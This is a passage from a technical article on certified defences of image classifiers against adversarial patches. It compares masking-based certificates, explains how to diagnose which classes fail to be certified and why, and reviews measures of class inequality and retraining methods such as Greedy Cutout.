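The small square object is hard to certify with all three certificates, and the tall one mainly with vertical strips. A block of this size shows the network only 0.6% of the picture from which to recognise the class, so blocks may do worse than these counts suggest. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, strips certified more pictures than blocks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Certificates based on small regions work better for classes with a distinctive texture, such as the coat of the African hunting dog. They should do badly on classes that are recognisable only by their overall shape, however large the object is.

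PatchGuard, the defence that held the ImageNet record of 26.0% before PatchCleanser, adds a masking step. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how PatchGuard leaves out a group of neighbouring regions when it counts the votes for a label. This limits what a patch can contribute, but it also removes some votes that the patch did not affect. The evidence for a small object, like that from a patch, all comes from one small area, so masking is likely to discount it too. PatchGuard should therefore favour classes whose evidence is spread out.

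PatchGuard's guarantee also depends heavily on choosing the right patch size. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* calls it "brittle", because a model prepared for one patch size has no certified robustness against even slightly larger patches. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues ran PatchGuard with a Vision Transformer, it certified no ImageNet images at a patch width of 96 pixels, so certified accuracy was zero for every class.

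### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation bounds the network's scores instead of counting votes. For each position of the patch, it lets every covered pixel take any value from black to white and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could reach. The picture is certified if the true label's score stays above all the others even in the least favourable combination of these values. The ranges grow wider than necessary because the calculation treats units as if they could all reach their worst values at once.

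Chiang and colleagues used this method for the first certified patch defence. Levine and Feizi report that it certified 60.4% of MNIST pictures against a 5-pixel patch, compared with 52.4% for their own method, which uses strips. On CIFAR-10 it certified only 30.3%, compared with 57.6% for strips, and its clean accuracy was below 50%. The method needs a separate calculation for every patch position and has not scaled to ImageNet.

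This certificate works best when the true label's score is far above the next one. An object's width has no direct effect, which may partly explain the good result on MNIST, where a narrow digit has few strips to vote for it. Similar classes should be harder to certify, because their scores are close and the overestimated ranges are likely to overlap. A small object that the patch can cover is no safer under this certificate than under the others.

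### CertMask's single round of masks

Newer masking schemes try to improve on double masking. CertMask uses a single round of masks. Lyu, Lin and colleagues report that it gives a Vision Transformer a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is 62.1%. If the claim held, many weak classes would presumably have improved, so the proof is worth checking carefully.

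The masks are arranged so that exactly $k$ of them cover the patch wherever it lies. In the main experiments of Lyu, Lin and colleagues, $k$ is 6, and for a 32-pixel patch the masks are 48 pixels wide. Their formula then gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. The recovery rule is as follows:

1. If all predictions agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and some label occurs exactly $k$ times, return that label.
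3. Otherwise, return the most frequent label.

If the network labels a picture of a dog correctly under every mask, the six masks that cover the patch still give "dog" after the attack, and in the worst case the attacker controls the other 1,170 predictions. If the attacker turns them all into "cat", "dog" occurs exactly six times and the rule returns the right answer. But if the attacker leaves one as "dog", that label occurs seven times and "cat" 1,169 times. No label occurs exactly six times, so the rule returns "cat".

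This doesn't take an especially clever attacker. Many masks cover most but not all of the patch, and the network may well still output "dog" for some of those. A slightly imperfect attack would then succeed even though a perfect one would fail.

Counting the labels differently would not solve the problem. Suppose that the six masks over one patch position give "dog" and all the others give "cat". This could be a dog picture with a patch at that position. It could also be a cat picture with a patch somewhere else, where the six masks over the patch still give "cat" but the attacker has turned the six predictions for the first position into "dog". The labels are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only these labels must get one of them wrong. PatchCleanser needs its second round of masks to tell the two cases apart.

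The four theorems in the CertMask paper show when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed to cover every position $k$ times. They do not prove that the recovery rule returns the true label, so the 75.5% is not certified accuracy in the sense of proven recovery.

The 75.5% may be the share of pictures that the network labels correctly under each mask applied on its own. The reported figures fit this reading. For a 3% patch, certified accuracy falls from 78.6% to 74.0% as $k$ rises from 1 to 6, as expected if more masks meant more conditions to meet. These values are also close to the 74.3% that Xiang and colleagues obtained for certified detection, which requires correct labels under single masks. If this reading is right, the 75.5% could still support a detection guarantee, with an alarm whenever the predictions disagree.

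Classes with medium-sized objects would do better under such a guarantee than under double masking, since a 48-pixel mask hides less than 5% of the image. An object no larger than the patch would still be completely hidden by some mask. The paper gives no results by class.

### Up to four masks for patched inputs

MRCert, which can also certify pictures that already contain a patch, instead requires more masks. For ImageNet pictures on which an attack had fooled the undefended network, Zhou and colleagues report that MRCert gave the right label with a certificate in 35.1% of cases with a 16-pixel patch and 24.8% with a 32-pixel patch. PatchCURE scored zero for both patch sizes, as their theory predicts.

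The drawback is a stricter condition on clean pictures. MRCert requires the same label under every combination of three masks to certify a clean picture, and under every combination of four to guarantee that every patched version of it will also get a certificate. Zhou and colleagues report the effect on certified accuracy for clean ImageNet pictures, using the same base classifier throughout.

| Condition | 16-pixel patch | 32-pixel patch |
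|---|---|---|
| Right under every two masks (PatchCURE) | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| Right under every three masks (MRCert) | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| Right under every four masks (MRCert, patched versions included) | 38.7% | 15.6% |

Four masks of the size that PatchCleanser uses for a 32-pixel patch can hide a third of the picture. Placed in a two-by-two group, they cover any object of up to 65 by 65 pixels, wherever it is. Two masks are guaranteed to hide an object 65 pixels wide only if it is at most 32 pixels high. Classes whose objects usually fill less than about 8% of the picture would therefore have almost no certificates for patched inputs, except where the label can be inferred from the background.

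The extra masks also seem to reduce certified accuracy most when there are similar classes to confuse. On ImageNette, going from two masks to four reduces certified accuracy against a 32-pixel patch from 93.7% to 66.7%, a loss of 29% of the certificates. On the full ImageNet, the loss is 71%. Zhou and colleagues report no figures by class, but if small objects and close lookalikes both reduce the number of certificates, an average of 15.6% is low enough that many classes could have none.

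## Finding weakly certified classes and the causes of their failures

Checking whether double masking can certify a picture produces 666 predicted labels as well as a yes-or-no result. These labels show which masks the network failed under and which wrong classes it predicted. That is enough to distinguish most of the causes described so far. Xiang and colleagues provide the two-mask predictions for ImageNet as a download with their code, so most of the diagnosis below can be done without running the network again.

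The published check stops at the first wrong prediction, but diagnosing a failure requires all 666 predictions. Saxena and colleagues compute these once per picture and use them for both the certificate and the defended classifier's answer, because double masking uses no other predictions.

For each class, the steps are:

1. Split the pictures without a certificate into clean errors and pictures that the defended classifier labels correctly.
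2. Count, for each mask position, the pictures that fail under that mask alone.
3. Count how many of the 666 pairs fail for each picture.
4. Note the wrong label that each picture receives most often.
5. Compare the class with other classes at equal object size.
6. Repeat the check with masks of another colour.

Only the last step requires new predictions.

### Fifty pictures of mugs

Suppose a dataset contains mugs and tumblers, which look alike except that a mug has a handle. The numbers here are invented, but the masks come from the standard ImageNet setting. Of 50 mug pictures, the defended classifier labels 42 correctly, and 18 of those have a certificate. Clean accuracy is therefore 84%, the certification rate among correctly labelled pictures is 43%, and certified accuracy is 36%. Of the 32 pictures without a certificate, 8 are clean errors and 24 are labelled correctly.

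Double masking can itself cause some of the clean errors. Suppose one mask over the handle changes the answer to "tumbler", and it stays "tumbler" under every second mask. The algorithm then acts as if the first mask had removed a patch, and returns "tumbler". These cases are easy to spot because most of the one-mask labels are still "mug". If 3 of the 8 clean errors are of this kind and the other 5 pictures get a wrong label under most masks, then 5 missing certificates come from ordinary errors and 27 from the masks.

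Real networks lose some clean accuracy this way. Saxena and colleagues' normally trained small network labelled 97.9% of traffic signs correctly without the defence and 93.8% with it. The loss could have been much larger, because each central mask caused errors on at least half the signs. In most of those cases a second mask must have changed the wrong answer, so the algorithm rejected it.

The split also depends on the recovery algorithm. Xiang and colleagues describe a variant called challenger masking that needs less computation. It takes two masks with conflicting labels, applies both at once and uses the result to decide which one to drop. It certifies exactly the same pictures but has lower clean accuracy, so the same network would seem to have more clean errors and a higher certification rate among the pictures it classifies correctly.

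The next table shows how many of the 27 pictures fail under each mask alone, laid out as the masks lie on the picture.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 13 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

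Most of these mugs have their handle on the right, where the counts are highest. The map is this clear only because the mugs are in similar positions. For a class whose objects appear all over the frame, it would be better to record each mask's position relative to the object's bounding box. Three of the 27 pictures don't appear in the map because they pass every test with one mask and fail only with pairs of masks.

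The number of failing pairs shows how many mask positions are decisive. If $k$ masks each cause an error whatever the second mask hides, the number of failing pairs is at least

$$666 - \frac{(36-k)(37-k)}{2},$$

which gives 36 for one mask, 71 for two and 288 for nine. A count near 36 or 71 therefore suggests one or two decisive positions. A count in the hundreds means that the network fails almost wherever a mask touches the object. If only a handful of pairs fail, it usually takes two masks together to hide enough.

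The 27 pictures fall into four groups based on these counts and the wrong labels. The table also includes the result of repeating the check with grey masks.

| Pictures | Where the failing masks fall | Failing pairs per picture | Most frequent wrong label | With grey masks | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Over the handle | 35 to 71 | Tumbler | 14 still fail | Hidden detail |
| 4 | All over the mug | 200 to 280 | Tumbler | 4 still fail | Similar class |
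| 5 | Over a mug that fills less than 5% of the picture | 1 to 35 | Sink, tray and other things in the background | 5 still fail | Object size |
| 3 | On the background | 20 to 46 | Carton | None still fail | Mask bias |

The same patterns should point to the same causes in other classes. If the cause is size, the mask position that fails moves with the object, and the wrong labels vary with the scene. Failures over one part of the object suggest that the masks hid an important detail, as with the Appenzeller's tail. Failures all over the object suggest that a similar class scored almost as high even before masking. These two patterns can overlap, and a picture with 120 failing pairs could fit either. Mask bias is the likely cause when a mask on plain background changes the predicted label to an unrelated class.

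Counting pictures is better here than counting pairs. Four of the 27 pictures have a similar class close behind, and those four could easily contribute 960 of about 1,900 failing pairs, so a count of pairs would make them look like half the problem.

### Is the class weak for its size?

Other classes also lose certificates on small objects, so five small mugs without a certificate don't show that mugs have a size problem. With only 50 pictures, certified accuracy within each size band is too noisy to standardise as described earlier. A better method for small classes is to take the certification rates from all the other classes and apply them to the mugs' sizes. The table excludes the five ordinary errors, and the rates for the other classes exclude ordinary errors too.

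| Share of the picture that the object fills | Mugs | Mugs with a certificate | Share certified in other classes | Certificates expected for mugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 8 | 1 | 35% | 2.8 |
| 10% to 40% | 20 | 7 | 75% | 15.0 |
| Over 40% | 17 | 10 | 85% | 14.5 |
| All | 45 | 18 | 77% | 32.3 |

If mugs were certified at the other classes' overall rate of 77%, 34.7 of the 45 would have a certificate. Adjusting for the mugs' sizes lowers the expected number to 32.3, but only 18 have one. Size therefore explains about 2 of the 17 missing certificates, and the other 14 or so need another explanation. The main source of error is the count of 18, since the rates for other classes come from thousands of pictures.

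### Changing the colour of the masks

Repeating the check on one class should take at most about three minutes, since Xiang and colleagues estimate 3 hours to 2 days per experiment on one graphics processor and a class is a thousandth of ImageNet's validation set. Their algorithms involve no randomness, and they expect reruns to differ by less than 0.1%, so if many pictures gain or lose a certificate under grey masks, the mask colour is almost certainly the reason.

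In the example, grey masks restore the certificates of all three "carton" pictures and one of the handle pictures. Suppose one of the 18 certified pictures also loses its certificate. Any change to the masks will make a few borderline pictures gain or lose certificates, so the losses should be counted too. The "carton" pictures are stronger evidence than the handle picture that the original masks caused the failures, because all three recover and they share an odd wrong label.

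The colour can also change which regions seem to matter. Jain and colleagues tested this with eight colours in LIME, a method that estimates how important each region of a picture is by blanking regions out. For a ResNet-50, the regions ranked most important agreed between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. Their network had no occlusion training, so the problem may be milder for PatchCleanser's. Still, especially for a convolutional network, I would not trust a map of failing positions until a second colour had given a similar one.

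If a failure persists under grey masks, the mask's shape may still be the cause. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that the shape can also mislead a network. Deleting the covered blocks, as described earlier, is a stricter test.

The diagnosis for the mugs is that the network needs the handle to tell them from tumblers. This dependence accounts for 15 of the 27 certificates lost to the masks, although with so few pictures the 95% confidence interval for the share is 37% to 72%. Four more pictures were close to being classified as "tumbler" wherever the mask fell. Better photographs of small mugs or a different mask colour would help far fewer pictures.

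### Measuring how unequal the classes are

Comparing two defences also requires a measure of how much certified accuracy differs between classes. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) adapts several such measures of inequality from welfare economics to robustness. These measures apply equally well to per-class certified accuracies $A_1, \dots, A_K$.

The worst-class value is the smallest of the $A_c$, and the range is the largest minus the smallest. The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, uses the differences between all pairs of classes:

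$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} |A_i - A_j|}{2K^2 \bar{A}},$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average over classes. It is 0 when all classes are equal and approaches 1 when a single class out of many has all the certificates.

Here are three invented classifiers with four classes each.

| Classifier | Certified accuracy by class | Average | Worst class | Range | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% | 70% | 10% | 80 points | 0.21 |
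| Second | 90%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 30% | 10% | 80 points | 0.50 |
| Third | 45%, 45%, 45%, 5% | 35% | 5% | 40 points | 0.21 |

For the first classifier, three of the six pairs of classes differ by 80 points and the other three don't differ. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it is 480 points. Dividing this by $2 \times 16 \times 70$ gives 0.21.

The worst-class value and the range are the same for the first two classifiers, though one has a single weak class and the other has three. The third classifier has a better range than the first, even though it is worse on every class. The Gini coefficient avoids both problems, but it depends on whether we count successes or failures. If we compute it from the shares of pictures *without* a certificate, the first classifier scores 0.50 and the second 0.21, so their order reverses. Anyone who reports a Gini coefficient for certified accuracy should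 therefore report the average too.

### What GF-Score found

Shah and colleagues start from an existing measure, the GREAT Score. For a picture with true label $y$, it is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big(p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j,\; 0\Big),$$

where $p_j$ is the network's confidence in label $j$, between 0 and 1. The paper treats this as a guaranteed minimum for the size of any change to the picture that could alter the answer. The size here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The original score averages $g$ over pictures from a generative model, and GF-Score averages it separately for each class. The class scores, weighted by their numbers of pictures, add up exactly to the original score.

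Shah and colleagues applied it to 22 networks trained to resist small changes, 17 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet. Cat was the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 networks and dog in the other four, while automobile was the strongest in ten. They conclude that the weakness comes from the data, since cats and dogs look alike, and not from how each network was trained. However, the 17 networks are not independent tests, because 11 of them share a lead author with at least one other.

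More robust networks also tended to have a larger range between classes. On CIFAR-10, the range was 0.11 for a network with an average score of 0.105 and 0.43 for one with an average of 0.488. Shah and colleagues see this as a tension between robustness and fairness. But a network whose scores are all close to zero can't have a large range, for the same reason that the third classifier above has a smaller range than the first. Their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality relative to the average, are mostly lower for the more robust networks. The network with the highest average on CIFAR-10 also has the lowest Gini coefficient, 0.105, and on ImageNet the coefficient falls from 0.454 for the least robust network to 0.299 for the most robust.

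Classes may not rank the same way for patches as they do on GF-Score. GF-Score concerns small changes spread over the whole picture, and its maximum is about 1.25. On the same scale, a 5-by-5-pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 picture can cause a change of up to 8.7, because each of its 75 colour values can change from one extreme to the other. GF-Score also averages a margin of confidence, while certified accuracy counts the pictures that pass a strict check. So a picture of a cat that fills the frame could have a small margin and still keep its label under every pair of masks.

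The strongest class in all five ImageNet networks has the identifier n12057211. Shah and colleagues call it cattail, but in ImageNet that identifier belongs to yellow lady's slipper, the orchid that PatchCleanser certified on every test picture. A distinctive appearance would help against both kinds of attack, though a single class can't show that the two rankings agree in general.

### A thousand classes with 50 pictures each

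With 1,000 classes, the worst-class value depends on only 50 of the 50,000 pictures. Those 50 may also have the wrong labels or belong to a class that duplicates another, and the selection effect discussed earlier makes the class look worse than it is. The range between the best and worst classes adds little for PatchCleanser, since the best classes are already at 100%.

The Gini coefficient has the opposite weakness. Raising one ImageNet class from 4% to the average would lower the coefficient by only about 0.001, so it can't show whether a fix for a single class has worked. Sampling error also inflates it. If all 1,000 classes had the same true rate of 62.1%, the coefficient would still be about 0.06 with 50 pictures per class.

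Shah and colleagues give a formula for the error. With probability $1-\delta$, every class score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi \ln(2K/\delta)}{4n}}$$

of its true value, where $n$ is the number of pictures per class. For 10 classes with 1,000 pictures each and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 0.069. For 1,000 classes with 50 pictures each it is 0.41, a third of the whole scale. The same inequality applied to certified accuracy gives 33 percentage points. It allows for the worst case and is usually too pessimistic, but it shows how quickly a guarantee for all classes at once weakens when there are many classes and few pictures in each.

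A compromise is to average the lowest 5% of classes, which on ImageNet means 50 classes and 2,500 pictures. This average is much steadier than the value for a single class and still changes when weak classes improve, as long as the classes are chosen using separate pictures. Publishing the values for all 1,000 classes would be better still, since readers could compute whichever measure they need.

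### Which classes matter

None of these measures depends on which classes have the high or low values. If a classifier certifies 90% of stop signs and 10% of parking signs, swapping the two figures would matter a great deal for a car using the classifier, but it would leave the average, worst-class value, range and Gini coefficient unchanged.

A weighted average $\sum_c w_c A_c$ can express the difference, but the weights can't be derived from the test set because they depend on how often each class occurs in use and how much harm an error does. A plain average is also a choice of weights, since it counts an Appenzeller as much as an ambulance. Shah and colleagues leave similar choices to the user. Their audit requires the worst class to reach a threshold that depends on the application. They also propose a penalised score, the average minus $\lambda$ times the range, and set $\lambda$ to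 0.5. At that value, one CIFAR-10 network drops from second place to fifth and all five ImageNet networks have negative scores. A smaller $\lambda$ would change both results.

Even well-chosen weights miss some of the harm, because per-class certified accuracy groups images by their true label. If a patch makes the model label a billboard as a stop sign, the error counts against billboards, and the figure for stop signs doesn't change. To find false stop signs, a defender has to check the wrong labels recorded for every other class in the diagnosis above.

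## Retraining and architecture changes

If a network needs the handle to recognise a mug, a defender can train it on mugs with the handle hidden. Switching to another network or changing the masks may also help. Each approach can raise average certified accuracy considerably, but the published results rarely show which classes gained.

### Why the proof survives retraining

The proof of double masking depends only on the base classifier's predictions under the defence's masks, so Xiang and colleagues state the theorem for any classifier. Retraining changes which pictures pass the check, but a picture that passes with the new network has the same guarantee as before.

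Certificates don't carry over when a network is retrained or its architecture changes, so the defender has to repeat the check on the exact network that will be used. Some pictures usually lose their certificates, so a reported gain is the number of new certificates minus the number lost. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, a gain of 4.2 percentage points could mean 2,100 new certificates and no losses, or 4,000 new certificates and 1,900 losses.

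The masks used in training can have any size, colour or position, because the proof concerns only the masks that the defence applies when it classifies a picture.

### Three kinds of occlusion training

Xiang and colleagues trained PatchCleanser with a form of Cutout, a general occlusion technique, masking two random 128-pixel squares in each picture. This adds almost no computation, but the squares often fall on parts of the picture that the network doesn't need, and then the network learns little from them.

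Greedy Cutout, which Saha, Yu and colleagues proposed in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, searches for damaging masks instead. It measures damage by the loss $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the network's confidence in the true label. Trying all 666 mask pairs on every training picture would take too long, so the method looks for one mask at a time. It uses 9 large masks, each 100 pixels wide, and 36 small ones, each 69 pixels wide. Both sets cover a patch 39 pixels wide (3% of the picture), and four small masks together cover each large one.

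1. Try each large mask on its own and keep the one with the highest loss.
2. Try the four small masks that cover it, and keep the worst of these.
3. Leave that small mask in place, add each large mask in turn, and keep the worst.
4. Try the four small masks that cover this second large mask, again with the first small mask in place, and keep the worst.
5. Train on two versions of the picture, one under the two large masks and one under the two small masks.

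This takes 26 runs of the network per picture. The search can miss a damaging pair if neither mask does much harm alone. For example, a network might recognise a dog by either its head or its tail and fail only when both are hidden. Hiding the head alone would then cause little loss, and the search might choose a different first mask.

Mask-aware training, by Saxena and colleagues, needs no search. For each training picture of a traffic sign, it draws one mask at random from the defence's 36. Half the time it draws the second from the 16 masks in the middle of the grid, and otherwise from all 36. It blacks out the areas under both masks and trains on the result, with the brightness varied by up to 30%. This training includes no unmasked signs, yet the retrained ResNet-50 still labels 97.9% of unmasked test signs correctly without the defence.

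The bias towards the centre is fairly mild. The four central masks cause most of the problems on traffic signs, and 27% of the training pictures have at least one of them. If both masks came from all 36 with equal probability, the share would be 21%.

### What random Cutout achieved

Xiang and colleagues trained three networks with and without random Cutout. The table shows certified accuracy with 36 masks, against a patch covering 2% of the image for ImageNet and Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower) and 2.4% for the other datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, each centred on one digit.

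| Dataset | ResNet, without → with Cutout | Vision Transformer | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.9% → 65.3% | 18.4% → 71.7% | 8.8% → 57.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8% → 53.6% | 54.2% → 69.2% | 32.6% → 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4% → 78.8% | 77.5% → 89.1% | 62.0% → 78.0% |
| Flowers-102 | 61.0% → 84.8% | 96.3% → 98.0% | 60.3% → 79.2% |
| ImageNet | 41.6% → 53.0% | 59.4% → 62.1% | 53.1% → 53.8% |

On SVHN, the ResNet's clean accuracy hardly changed (96.6% and 96.9%), so nearly all of the gain came from a higher certification rate. As with traffic signs, the label of a house number depends on a small central shape. Evidently the ResNet could learn to recognise most digits from the parts that two masks leave visible, but ordinary training did not require this.

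The Vision Transformer gained only 2.7 points on ImageNet. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of training on ImageNet.

### What a search for damaging masks adds

Greedy Cutout gave the same transformer higher certified accuracy than random Cutout did, especially for larger patches. The table shows the change in certified accuracy on ImageNet from random to Greedy Cutout, with 36 masks. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network.

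| Network | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch | Clean accuracy, 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 65.2% → 65.6% | 61.2% → 63.1% | 58.1% → 62.3% | 83.1% → 82.0% |
| ResNet | 59.2% → 63.9% | 54.3% → 58.9% | 50.9% → 56.6% | 81.1% → 80.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 63.1% → 66.5% | 58.3% → 61.8% | 55.0% → 59.4% | 82.1% → 81.0% |

Saha and colleagues also compared other ways to choose the training masks. For the ResNet and a 3% patch, random Cutout gave 50.9%, and random masks from the defence's own sets gave 50.3%. Masks placed over the regions that most influence the network's answer, as identified by Grad-CAM, gave 51.1%. Greedy Cutout gave 56.6%, and a slower version that tries all 36 small masks in each round gave 57.6%. So the search matters far more than matching the shape of the defence's masks. The poor result for Grad-CAM suggests that the most damaging mask is often not the one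 over the most important region, perhaps because the mask's edges also affect the answer.

### How far to trust the traffic-sign result

Mask-aware training raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 on traffic signs from 4.8% to 60.0%, and that of the small network from 1.7% to 53.5%. Retraining lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy with the defence from 96.1% to 93.7%, but raised its accuracy under an actual attack from 74.6% to 85.7%. Before retraining, the ResNet was less accurate under that attack with the defence (74.6%) than without it (76.6%), because it mislabelled so many masked signs.

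However, the baseline networks that Saxena and colleagues used had no occlusion training, whereas PatchCleanser normally uses random Cutout. The gain of 55 points is therefore evidence that occlusion training helps with traffic signs, but not that mask-aware training beats Cutout. Cutout alone produced a gain of 64 points with a ResNet on SVHN. The results from Saha and colleagues also suggest that drawing masks from the defence's own set adds little. The remaining difference from Cutout is the bias towards the centre, which changes the training images only moderately and which nobody has tested separately.

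Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once. A gain of 55 points would be unlikely to disappear in a second run, but smaller differences are less certain. For a ResNet trained with random Cutout on SVHN, Xiang and colleagues report 65.3% certified accuracy, while Saha and colleagues report 55.5% with nominally the same recipe and patch size.

There is also no certified figure for speed-limit signs after retraining, and the overall figure of 60.0% could be reached even if none of them were certified. Retraining removed the peak of errors under single central masks in the small network, so it probably helped some speed-limit signs, but certification also requires correct labels under pairs of masks.

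### When occlusion training harms a class

Training can't restore evidence that the masks remove, though it can teach a network to use the evidence that remains visible. If speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 become identical under some pair of masks, any network, however it is trained, must give both masked images the same label, so at most one of the signs can have a certificate.

Occlusion training may also affect which of several similar classes can be certified. Suppose that the signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same under some masks, and that 45% of such training pictures show a 50, 30% show a 30 and 25% show an 80. The average loss is lowest when the network's confidences match these shares, so it labels every such picture "50". Only the 50 signs can then pass the checks that use these masks. If the network also becomes biased toward "50" when the digit is partly visible, clean accuracy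 on the 30 and 80 signs will fall too.

Exhaustive search gives some evidence of this problem. Saha and colleagues expected training on the worst of all 666 mask pairs to come close to the best possible result. With a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, it reached only 70.2%, against 74.3% for the greedy search with the same small masks. On SVHN the two were about equal, at 78.1% and 77.9%. The worst pair may often hide everything useful in the picture, so that training on it teaches the network to guess, while a slightly less damaging pair leaves something to learn from.

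Some classes may also lose much more accuracy than the average. Greedy Cutout lowered the Vision Transformer's clean accuracy on ImageNet by 1.1 points, a net loss of 550 correctly classified pictures. That could be one picture in about half the classes, or 22 pictures in each of 25 classes. Classes with close lookalikes seem the most likely to lose accuracy, because a small change in the network's scores can switch a picture to the lookalike's label.

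### Different networks under the same masks

A Vision Transformer without occlusion training certifies 59.4% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, compared with 53.0% for a ResNet trained with random Cutout. Changing the architecture can therefore help more than retraining. Xiang and colleagues attribute the transformer's lead to its greater tolerance of missing pixels.

The comparison depends on the training, though. ResMLP is 11.5 points ahead of the ResNet without Cutout, but the gap is less than a point with it. After Greedy Cutout training, the convolutional ConvNeXt is slightly ahead of the Vision Transformer for a 1% patch (66.5% against 65.6%) and slightly behind for a 2% patch. These gaps don't measure the effect of architecture alone, because the networks also differ in size and pretraining data.

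Retraining on black squares and replacing a ResNet should both help classes that lose certificates because the mask's appearance misleads the network. ResNets are the most easily misled by black squares, and training on them removes much of the problem. Combining the two remedies may therefore help less than the sum of their separate gains. Neither should help much when a mask hides the object completely, unless the new network makes better use of the background. These expectations are inferred from the causes of failure, since none of the comparisons reports results by class.

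### Mixing small and large receptive fields

In an ordinary transformer, the receptive field of each internal feature (the part of the picture that can influence it) soon covers the whole picture, so a patch can corrupt every feature. Double masking must therefore blank out pixels and rerun the entire network for each mask. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reduces this computation by splitting the network in two. In the early layers, blocks of the picture exchange information only within small groups, so a patch corrupts only the groups it touches. The defence runs these layers once, applies double masking to the resulting features, and reruns only the later layers for each mask.

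The table shows results for a 12-layer transformer on ImageNet against a 2% patch. The undefended network has 83.7% clean accuracy and processes 192 images per second.

| Shape of the groups | Layers with small receptive fields | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Pictures per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strips, 32 pixels wide | 12 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| Strips, 32 pixels wide | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
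| Strips, 32 pixels wide | 0 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |
| Strips, 16 pixels wide | 0 | 82.5% | 53.8% | 8.3 |
| Squares, 32 pixels wide | 12 | 71.3% | 46.8% | 158.1 |
| Squares, 32 pixels wide | 0 | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |

The version with 12 layers of strips is almost as fast as the undefended network and still certifies far more images than PatchGuard, which certifies 26.0%. A larger transformer with strips in all its layers raises certified accuracy from 44.2% to 47.7%, but runs at less than a third of the speed.

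The rows with no small-field layers are the most informative about classes. In these rows, the network is an ordinary transformer, so the three versions should differ mainly in the shape and number of their masks. Clean accuracy is nearly the same for all three, but certified accuracy is 14 points lower with wide strips than with squares.

Switching to strips for speed should reduce certified robustness most for classes of narrow objects. A 32-pixel patch can touch two neighbouring strips, so each mask has to blank out at least two whole strips, or 29% of the picture. Two masks can blank out four neighbouring strips. If the strips are vertical, that hides any object up to 97 pixels wide, however tall it is. An obelisk 45 pixels wide and 180 tall would disappear completely, whereas two of PatchCleanser's square masks can hide at most 71% of it.

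### More and smaller masks

The main drawback of using more masks is the extra time. The defended Vision Transformer takes 79 milliseconds for an unattacked picture with 4 masks and 672 with 36. The times are 60 and 570 milliseconds for the ResNet, and 92 and 835 for ResMLP. Time grows roughly in proportion to the number of masks because most unattacked pictures need only the first round. Certification grows faster because it depends on the number of mask pairs, which rises from 45 with 9 masks to 666 with 36.

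Better training can partly make up for using fewer masks at inference. Saha and colleagues certified 57.7% of ImageNet images against a 3% patch with 9 masks after training with Greedy Cutout. With Random Cutout, they needed 36 masks to reach 58.1%. A defender who can't run 36 masks on every image could therefore do the extra computation once, during training.

Retraining and smaller masks probably help different classes. For a 39-pixel patch, one of the 9 large masks completely hides a 60-pixel square object in 56% of the object's possible positions, compared with 13% for a set of 36 smaller masks. Classes whose objects are about this size should gain more from smaller masks than from retraining. A traffic sign's digits, by contrast, may be small enough to be completely hidden by either size of mask.

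### Does a higher average help the weakest class?

For classes with equal numbers of test pictures, simple arithmetic gives the worst possible case. If the average certified accuracy over $K$ classes is $A$, the weakest class must have at least

$$1 - K(1-A),$$

which is informative only if $A$ is greater than $1 - 1/K$. Greedy Cutout raised the Vision Transformer's average on CIFAR-10 from 87.9% to 92.0%, so with ten classes the weakest must now be at 20% or higher. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the average would have to exceed 99.9% before it guaranteed anything about the weakest one.

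Training that raises average certified accuracy often fails to raise it for the weakest class. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, where the certificate covers small changes spread over the whole picture. Of two networks used as starting points, one was trained on noisy pictures and the other also on adversarial ones. The adversarially trained network had the higher average in eight of nine combinations of noise level and size of change. In those eight, its weakest class was better in three, equal in three and worse in two. In one combination, its average was 69.0% compared with 58.6% for the other network, but the weakest class was at 26% for both.

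Each class had only 50 test pictures, so a difference of one or two pictures means little. Patch certificates may also behave differently. But the 4% for Appenzeller and screen comes from a network already trained with random Cutout, so those classes were still low despite the higher average. It is unknown whether Greedy Cutout would improve them, because Saha and colleagues report only averages.

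### Training for the weakest classes

Standard training minimises the average loss over all pictures, so it can accept a large loss in one class for small gains in many others. Class reweighting changes this balance. With $R_k$ as the average loss on class $k$ and $w_k$ as its weight, it looks for network weights $\theta$ that minimise

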